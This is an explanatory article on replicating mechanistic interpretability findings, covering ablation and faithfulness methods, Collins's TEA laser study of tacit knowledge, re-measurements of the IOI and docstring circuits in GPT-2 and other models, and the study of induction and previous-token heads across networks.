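# Independent replication of mechanistic interpretability results

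## What is being replicated, and what replicators can be given

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The typical result is a claim about one trained network, such as that a few of its components do a particular job or that a certain pattern in its internal numbers represents a certain concept. A replication is an attempt by other people to reach the same result.

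Replications mostly serve to check a claim, but they also provide evidence about whether the paper contains what a competent outsider needs to do the work. Replicators start with what the original team provides, which is nearly always a paper, often code, and sometimes the trained network or a few hours of the team's time. If they can't make progress until someone sends a file or answers questions, then some of the field's practical knowledge is missing from its papers.

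### Networks, circuits and features

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for each token that might come next. For every token position it keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

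Here hˡ is the vector after layer l. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. The term aˡ comes from the layer's *attention heads*, which move information between positions, so the end of a sentence can use information from its beginning. The term fˡ comes from the *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer*, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

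The matrices make up the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network produces on one input. The weights can be saved in a file, and a replicator who has that file can recompute every activation.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out one task. The standard small example has two attention heads. Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a model continues with "urs". The first head records at the earlier "urs" that the previous token was "D". The second head, at the final "D", finds that record and raises the logit of "urs".

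The evidence that these heads do the job comes mostly from *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output with something else to see what the component contributes. Suppose a component outputs only two numbers (real ones output far more), and on some sentence they are (3, 4). Zero ablation replaces them with (0, 0), mean ablation with the component's average output over many sentences, and resample ablation with its output on one other sentence.

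Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output, one that the rest of the network may never have received in training, so a drop in performance might only show that the network performs poorly on unfamiliar input. Averages can have the same problem. If the component's outputs lie on a circle, at (3, 4), (−4, 3), (−3, −4) and (4, −3), their average is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, where no real output falls.

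*Activation patching* is the resample version, and it takes three runs. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the first run gives the model "The capital city of France is", and the answer is "Paris". The second run replaces France with Italy, and the answer is "Rome". All activations from both runs are stored. The third run repeats the French sentence but gives one component the activation it had in the Italian run. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component was necessary for producing "Paris". The reverse experiment, an Italian run with one French activation, shows how far the component alone can restore "Paris".

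To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. *Faithfulness* is how much of the full model's performance on the task then remains, which is the sense that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, take over from earlier circuit papers. (The test is not perfectly clean, since ablating the surroundings also changes the context in which the circuit runs, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out.)

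A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. In a network that plays a board game, the property could be whether a given square is empty. Given many labeled pairs of activation values such as (3, 4), a probe might learn that the property holds whenever the second number is larger than the first. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

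Single neurons turn out to be poor units for this kind of study, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suspicion is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and give each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions, which researchers call *features*, from a large dictionary:

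x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, each of length 1. The f's give the strength of each feature on this input and are never negative, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small:

(squared distance between x and the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. Suppose the activation is again (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The error is zero either way, so the solutions differ only in their penalty. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first solution and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so using one feature gives a lower loss than using two. (The true optimum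 is 4.95 of the third direction, because reducing the strength slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error.) If λ is 10 instead, the loss is lowest when no feature is used and the error is the full 25. A useful λ lies somewhere below 10, and the user has to find it by trial and error.

A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to approximate a layer's computation rather than only to reconstruct the activations at one place. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to all later layers.

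### Four ways to repeat a result

Researchers have no agreed definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, was swapping its definitions of the two words. Their meanings on a badge from April 2020 are therefore the reverse of their meanings on one from June 2020. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a review of 34 definitions of these and related terms that found none that everybody accepts.

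Replications are easier to tell apart by what the second team does anew. In a *rerun*, the team runs the original code on the original materials. In a *reimplementation*, it writes new code for the original experiment. In *retraining*, it retrains either the network or the SAE used to study it, then repeats the analysis. In a *transfer test*, it looks for the same mechanism in a different model.

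A rerun catches code that needs an unlisted package, crashes, or prints a different number from the one in the write-up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which used an AI agent to check interpretability studies, documents all three problems, including a score of 0.72 where the original was 0.66. With complete, working code, an exact match is usually easy to get, so it proves rather little. A bug will produce the same wrong number on both computers. Desai and colleagues conclude that outsiders who rerun an experiment without examining it add nothing material to what the original team had already shown by repeating it.

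Reimplementation is much better at exposing bugs. Someone rewriting the experiment must settle every detail, such as which average to substitute for an ablated component, over which sentences, and at which token positions. The replicator therefore notices details missing from the paper, and if the original code does something other than what the paper describes, the two sets of results will probably differ. This work is slow and brings little credit, so there is less of it than there should be. When the results disagree, the bug may also be in the new code. And a reimplementation usually uses the same trained network as the original, in which case it cannot reveal that the finding is a quirk of that network.

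Testing whether a result holds beyond one trained model requires retraining. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between conclusions about one trained model and conclusions about the procedure that produced it, including the architecture, the training data and the way of choosing starting weights. They trained Google's language model BERT 25 times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. On most benchmarks the original BERT fell inside the range of the 25 new ones, but it beat them all on one and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. The team worked at Google and followed the original code, but could not reproduce the original BERT exactly; the exact training data was no longer available. Variation between runs can be far larger. Desai and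 colleagues mention an experiment in which sixteen training runs of a small image classifier, all with the same settings, ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

Retraining cannot expose a fault in the analysis itself, because a method that finds an attractive structure in every network will find it in all 25.

Transfer tests check whether a finding holds in models other than the one studied. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, or even in a GPT-2 Small trained from a different random seed. If mechanisms recur across models, work on small networks carries over to large ones. Otherwise, every network needs its own investigation.

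Desai and colleagues rank such efforts by how much of the original experiment they vary, and propose that when two studies conflict, the one that varies more should generally prevail. That seems wrong for interpretability, where a claim about a circuit is usually a claim about one network. If a careful reimplementation finds the circuit in that network and a transfer test fails to find it in another, the sensible conclusion is that both are right. The failed transfer limits the claim without refuting it. A successful transfer makes the original finding more believable but doesn't correct any mistakes in its published numbers.

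### What the original team can hand over

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, sort AI studies by what their authors have shared: text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. They also say that an article cannot cover every design decision, so anyone working without the code has to make many assumptions.

Interpretability needs a slightly longer list of what replicators can be given. It includes the *written description*, meaning papers, appendices and public posts, and the *artefacts*, meaning code, datasets and trained weights. A team that receives the weights can skip the training, but then it won't find out whether it could have done the training itself.

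Replicators can also be given *tuning knowledge*, meaning knowledge of which settings, fixes and warning signs make a training run work. People sometimes write this down. Bricken and colleagues, for example, attach an appendix of advice for readers who want to train their own SAEs. Tuning knowledge matters more than usual with SAEs because they spent some time looking for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory, so researchers have to rely on experience. Finally, replicators may have personal contact, either by emailing the authors or through a former colleague of theirs who now works in the same place as the replicators.

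Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and the affiliations listed on a paper are a poor guide to it. Miller and colleagues, for example, tested the best-known circuit in GPT-2, the one for indirect object identification (completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary"). None of the three had belonged to the team that found the circuit, and they wrote their own software, but they tested it in the same network. In their acknowledgements, they also thank Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the original circuit paper, for helping them understand and reproduce a different piece of work, an algorithm for finding circuits automatically. Talking to a paper's authors is the quickest way to avoid pointless misunderstandings, but because Miller and colleagues had this help, their success in rebuilding the experiments cannot show that the papers alone would have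 been enough. An official public codebase for the algorithm was also available.

### Collins's laser study

The classic evidence that publications can leave out something essential comes from physics. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The device was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Much had been written about it, but Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried.

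The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or from people who moved between the two. The informant also had to have built one. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Some of this was secrecy. The universities were competing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for anyone else to do it. The more interesting failures occurred because the builders themselves did not know which features of their lasers mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its electrical transformer, which people at the time thought quite insignificant. For another model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression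 that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But a second British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins called what was missing *tacit knowledge*, meaning what people know how to do but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. He still held this view decades later, saying in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021) that science is more like learning a language or a culture than like following formulae.

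He was careful about how much his lasers could prove. He allowed that a laboratory might yet build one from publications only, and he called his case untypically suitable for his thesis, since the field was new and so much of the skill was visible in hardware. Nor were all the publications alike. The early ones were mostly claims to priority, but a later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. (The first thing one American group did with that article was to phone its authors and ask whether the tolerances were really correct.)

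Replication should be easier for software than for lasers, because code is a written source that records many decisions prose leaves out. A team can also release its trained weights, which is like supplying a finished laser, but having the finished product doesn't teach the recipient how to make it. One British laboratory bought a commercial TEA laser after failing to build its own. The purchase presumably gave it a working beam but taught nobody there to build lasers. Similarly, a team that downloads another team's SAE can use it without learning how to train one.

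The help that replicators needed is therefore evidence about what publications preserve, though it must be interpreted with care. The most informative case is a team that fails with the paper alone, receives one more thing, and then succeeds, because the paper evidently lacked that thing. A team that had the code and the authors' help from the start is less informative, since it may have needed neither. Success from the text alone is impressive, but it depends partly on the reader's expertise. The number of visits that Collins's laboratories required varied with the expertise they already had, and a researcher who has trained fifty autoencoders knows a good deal that a paper leaves out. Failure from the text alone is the most ambiguous outcome. The paper may have omitted something essential, or the result may have been wrong, and often the only way to tell is for somebody to succeed later.

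## Published circuits measured again in the same model

GPT-2 Small is public, so a team that doubts a published circuit in it can download the exact network the original team studied and change only the measurement code. If the new score differs from the published one, the team can look for the cause by changing one measurement choice at a time.

The circuit that has received most of this attention is the one for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presented in *Interpretability in the Wild*. (It is famous enough that GPT-5 can describe it, in an answer that appears in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though GPT-5 credits it to Anthropic.)

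### The IOI circuit and its 87%

The model receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To get the right answer, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

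The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first "John" by another route |
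| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do the name movers' job if someone ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends to the logits with what it sends on a sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Replacing three heads in the last layers caused the largest falls. They then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on towards the input. They also tested whether the heads match their labels. Given a name, each of the three name movers pushed that name into the top five output tokens more than 95%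 of the time, while an average head did so less than 20% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because backup heads took over their role.

To score the whole circuit, they ablated every head outside it and computed

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) × 100%

where F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) is the average logit difference that remains when only the circuit works normally. F(M) was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so F(C) was 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 is 87%.

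The replacement values were averages over "ABC sentences", which follow the same templates but contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Because no name occurs twice, a head's average output preserves the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but contains no information about which name is right.

Wang and colleagues recognized that their 26-head circuit could be incomplete despite its score of 87%. They also scored a simplified circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 below the full model's, so half the heads gave a better score, about 97%. In another test, they removed the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the full model. The two still behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the most damaging choice found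 sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly the whole original logit difference, so components outside the circuit could evidently perform much of the same function.

### Scoring the same circuit in other ways

Miller and colleagues used their software, AutoCircuit, to score the same circuit again under other conditions. They list six choices that anyone who runs such an experiment has to make:

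- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole layers, attention heads or single neurons;
- whether to ablate a component, a single connection between two components, or a whole path from input to output;
- what to put in place of the original value (zero, an average, the value from another sentence, or random noise);
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at those where the circuit is supposed to be inactive;
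- whether to start from a normal run and damage it, or from a run on an altered sentence and repair it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The choice between ablating components and ablating connections matters a great deal for IOI. When a researcher ablates a head, every later component receives the replacement value, whereas ablating one connection changes only what the component at its far end receives. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, so a previous token head could still send its output straight to a name mover, although the circuit contains no such connection.

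When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Faithfulness is supposed to measure whether the circuit behaves like the model, so a circuit at 150% is as far from the model as one at 50%. Miller and colleagues call the result concerning because this version of the test corresponds most closely to what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

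The score dropped when Miller and colleagues took the replacement values from single ABC sentences instead of averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. It also dropped when they ablated at every token position.

The templates come in two name orders. In the ABBA order the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary"), and in the BABA order it comes second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary"). Wang and colleagues pooled the two. Miller and colleagues scored them separately and found that BABA sentences consistently scored better, so the published figure depends partly on the proportion of each order in the dataset.

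The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. The other order gives substantially higher scores on the real data, partly because of sentences on which the full model hardly prefers either name. If the full model's logit difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that sentence scores 10,000%, and Miller and colleagues found some that scored even higher. The original order seems better for a single summary figure because a few such sentences can't badly distort it.

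The average doesn't show how much the results differ between sentences. Even the middle half of the results spans as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit that is far too strong on some sentences and far too weak on others can have a respectable average while matching the model on few of them.

### The missing sample size

The paper by Wang and colleagues contains almost everything needed to repeat the original measurement, including the templates, the reason for using ABC sentences, the rule that averages must come from the same template, and a formula that shows the order of averaging. They also released code, but they did not report how many ABC sentences went into each average.

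Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as the set of ABC sentences grows. In their paper, they write that Wang and colleagues used around seven per template, and they have also reported that about four are enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still contains information about particular names and pushes the model towards them, whereas an average over many sentences only removes information.

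The small number looks like an accident. The official open-source implementation divides the requested number of sentences among the templates, so a request for 100 sentences with 15 templates produces about seven for each. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with a different codebase, so this explanation is an inference, but Miller and colleagues think that both codebases probably contained the same lines.

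Someone working from the paper alone would sensibly have used a large sample and got a score above 87%, and could not have told whether the new code or the old result was wrong. The slip had made the circuit look worse than it would have with a larger sample. The inductance in Collins's laser study is comparable because the builders there also left out a detail that they did not know mattered, but here the missing detail was in a file that anyone could read.

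Arthur Conmy helped with ACDC, his circuit-finding algorithm. He and his co-authors had tested ACDC and two other search methods on tiny transformers. They knew the correct circuits in these models because a compiler called Tracr had translated short programs directly into the weights. All three methods had seemed to miss parts of those circuits.

One of the programs reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. An attention head uses one connection from the input only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the value on that connection with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems useless, but replacing it with zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had used zeros to decide which connections were correct, while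 their search methods used values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues used values from other inputs for both steps, and also changed two of the three methods to rate connections instead of components. All three methods then found the correct circuits perfectly.

Miller and colleagues do not say what Conmy told them, so readers cannot tell from the acknowledgement whether the mismatch would have been visible without his help.

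### Docstrings and athletes

Their second case is a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described in a 2023 online post. It belongs to a four-layer transformer without MLP layers, and the task is to complete the documentation of a Python function. If the function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the documentation already describes load and size, the next word should be "files".

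In Heimersheim and Janiak's test, the right argument got the highest logit 58% of the time with the circuit and 56% with the full model. They tested heads rather than connections, and replaced values at every token position with those from another prompt. They had also specified the positions at which each part of the circuit works. When Miller and colleagues took those positions into account, the score fell sharply for both heads and connections. They conclude that the model does significant computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

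This is more serious than the changes in the IOI score because it concerns a specific part of the claim, the positions, which the original test had not checked. Ablating connections also gave much lower scores with values from another prompt than with averages. Miller and colleagues remark that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit much less, or somewhat more, depending on which of the two they had tried. Heimersheim gave feedback on Miller and colleagues' work, so they had at least some contact with one of the circuit's discoverers.

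The third case comes from a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the values outside the circuit with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%. When they used average values instead, its accuracy was much higher.

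The score of 0% is below the one-third expected from guessing because the replacement values carried the name of the wrong sport and pushed the model towards it. Replacement values averaged over many athletes don't favour any one sport. Nanda and colleagues also wanted to find where in the model the recall happens, and never claimed to have the full circuit. Ablating the part where recall happens destroys performance with either kind of replacement. Miller and colleagues therefore say that their result "doesn't negate" Nanda and colleagues' hypothesis.

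### Comparison with random circuits

A score such as 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by turning three expectations about an ideal circuit into statistical tests.

The first test, equivalence, checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally good at the task. If they are, each should outperform the other on about half the inputs, and Shi and colleagues accept anything between 40% and 60%. For the independence test, they ablate the circuit. If it contained everything the model uses for the task, the remaining parts' scores should be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for superfluous connections. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of that path's connections, and measure how much the score changes.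 They repeat this at least a thousand times to estimate the typical effect of removing a useless connection. A connection in the real circuit counts as necessary if removing it changes the score more than about 90% of those removals did.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models. Three of those four were the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. The fourth was GPT-2 Small's circuit for the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

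The compiled circuits passed all three tests, as expected. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues contradict themselves on the docstring circuit. In their main table it passes minimality, but in an appendix they report that fewer than half of its connections can be distinguished from useless ones.

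No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit came closest and outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs. This result is probably compatible with the median of well over 100% that Miller and colleagues found for the same circuit, because the settings differed. Shi and colleagues used the ACDC settings, which ablate at every token position, and Miller and colleagues had already seen scores fall when they did that. Either result would be misleading if reported without its settings.

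These strict tests are easy to fail because, with enough data, a statistical test will detect even a tiny imperfection. An inexact explanation can still be useful, so the size of the imperfection is more informative than the failed test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. At least by this measure, both circuits contain many unnecessary connections.

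The circuits did much better in the comparison with random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating the same number of the model's other connections, chosen at random. The original teams had clearly found parts of the network that matter for these tasks.

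Shi and colleagues used new statistics, but their measurements are closer to a rerun of earlier work than those of Miller and colleagues. They built much of their software on the public ACDC code, and one of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had helped to develop ACDC. Their greater-than circuit was the simplified version from the ACDC study, not the original. Any mistake in the shared code or in the simplification would have affected their results as well.

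### The worst cases

Averages also hide individual failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for the inputs on which the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits differ most from their full models. Each test runs the circuit on one prompt and takes the values for everything outside the circuit from a second prompt.

In one of the worst docstring cases, the correct next argument is "node", and the full model ranks it first by a wide margin. The circuit ranks "file" first, "line" second and "node" third. "File" and "line" don't occur in the first prompt but are arguments of the function in the second prompt, which was only supposed to provide neutral filler. In another bad case, the model correctly predicts "names", but the circuit predicts "image", which is again an argument of the function in the second prompt.

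These cases count against the docstring circuit as a complete account, even though the wrong answer came from the test itself, much as it did for the athletes. That answer could only reach the output because components outside the circuit carry argument names there. If the circuit contained everything that matters for choosing an argument, the source of the filler would make no difference. The cases also fit the earlier sign that the circuit leaves out relevant token positions.

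The greater-than circuit's failures are less severe. Even on one of its ten worst pairs, where the first year is 1694, the circuit and the model both rank "95" as the most likely ending. The next two endings are "99" and "97" for the circuit and "97" and "96" for the model, all of which are correct.

### Searching for the circuit again

All the replicators so far started from the published list of components. They tested whether those components are enough, but did not test whether a new search would choose them. Searching by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly use algorithms, which lets them run the same search many times and compare the results.

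Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured published circuits again in the same model with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a leading search method. Ablating every connection in a separate run would be slow, so the method estimates the effect. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in activation between a normal input and an altered one by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If the activation differs by 2 and the output changes by 0.3 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.6.

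The rate may change between the normal and the altered input, which would make the estimate wrong. The "IG" part of the method reduces this error by averaging the rate measured at several points in between. Méloux and colleagues then kept the 30 connections with the largest estimated effects, and added more if those did not form a path from input to output.

The agreement between two circuits was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 have an index of 15 / 25 = 0.6.

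One experiment resampled the same set of prompts, so that some occurred more than once and others not at all. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.790 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, entirely new prompts changed the circuit less than resampling the old ones did, perhaps because a sample with many repeats contains fewer different examples.

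These averages cover three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) and three models, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits were more stable in GPT-2 than in the Llama models, where the method often did badly. On IOI in one Llama model, for example, it returned circuits of 3 to 12 connections that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability matters little.

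The greater-than results for the same model are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings, and six of them produced circuits whose output differed from the model's on about 20% of inputs. Yet the overlap of these six circuits with a typical circuit ranged from 1 (complete) to 0.086 (almost none). A researcher who had tried only one combination would have reported a circuit with a decent score without knowing that a nearly disjoint one scored just as well.

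These results mean that a good score can't show that a search has found the only circuit, or the right one. They don't directly test the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, who looked for the heads by hand and examined what each group of heads does.

### Components, number and explanation

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they do not claim to have refuted the IOI circuit. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that as well. Replacing them with averages over ABC sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to select between the names. A circuit may therefore score well on one task and poorly on the other without either score being wrong.

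This reply is good where the original team had stated the narrower task, as Wang and colleagues did. It works less well where the test did not match the claim. A circuit specified as connections at particular positions should work when everything else is ablated, and a better result in a test that leaves other connections intact is no defence. Miller and colleagues make the same point, and recommend that the test ablate individual connections if the circuit is specified as connections, and treat positions separately if the circuit specifies them.

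Of the three things Wang and colleagues published, the list of components has replicated best. Two teams that used different software found that the heads on the list matter far more for the task than random parts of the model. Some of the connections between the heads are unnecessary, and the list is probably incomplete, but Wang and colleagues had already reported signs of both problems.

The 87% figure came from one procedure, with one mix of name orders and an unusually small sample. Other defensible procedures give quite different figures for the same circuit, so 87% is not a property of the circuit itself. Comparing it with another circuit's score, measured in a different way, provides very little information.

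The rule of finding the repeated name and avoiding it describes the model's average behaviour well, but the circuit that is supposed to carry it out can be very inaccurate on individual sentences. The best support for the rule comes from an experiment that involved no ablation. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when both do. They tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives her something. The share of sentences in which the full model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it was 0.4%.

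Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behave on these sentences in ways their analysis doesn't cover. Still, the result doesn't depend on any of the six choices. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment, although it requires only the public model and the sentence templates in Wang and colleagues' appendix.

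## The same mechanism looked for in other networks

The published IOI circuit is a list of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The list can't be used to locate the circuit in another network, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 2 and 5 in a layer, together with their weights, would leave the network's outputs exactly the same. A team looking for the circuit in a second network therefore first has to decide what would count as finding it.

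### What would make two circuits the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes an answer from neuroscience. No two brains are identical, but researchers still recognise the same type of cell in both. Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in different networks might correspond:

- function: the components do the same job;
- development: they appear at a similar point in training;
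- position: they sit at a similar depth, counted either in layers or as a fraction of the whole network;
- relation: they connect to other components in the same way;
- configuration: their weights have a similar geometry.

Trott considers only function strictly necessary, though agreement on the others makes it more believable that two circuits are the same. Position can be informative because layers, unlike heads, have a meaningful order. For example, Trott suggests in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that early layers may track superficial relationships between tokens and later layers more abstract ones.

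The accompanying experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models that comes with copies saved during training. Trott took four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each, with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. In each model, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, scoring every head by the average share of its attention that goes to that token. A head that gives the previous token 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention at three positions scores 0.8.

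The heads appeared at a very consistent point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The curves of the top score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. The heads' position varied more than their timing, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

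Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so he did not test function, the one criterion that the framework treats as necessary. The experiment is still useful as a minimum test. If even such a simple head had appeared at unpredictable times in near-identical models, there would be little hope that findings about anything more complicated would replicate. The experiment also needed little compute, because the saved models are public and Trott could analyse them on a laptop.

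### Induction heads

A previous-token head is one of two heads in the circuit that continues "Mr D" with "urs" after an earlier "Mr Dursley". The other, called an *induction head*, raises the logit of "urs".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by a test that works in any transformer. They give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on phrases memorised in training.

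Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models become much better at *in-context learning*, which the team measured as how much more accurately a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their main hypothesis was that induction heads are responsible for most of this ability in transformers of every size. They rated their evidence as strong for small models without MLP layers, where ablating the heads removed nearly all in-context learning, but for large models they had mostly correlations.

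They also invited outside researchers to comment and printed two replications at the end of the paper. In one, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads reliably appear in two-layer transformers without MLP layers, the type in which Anthropic had first described them. The previous-token heads were in the first layer and the induction heads in the second, as expected.

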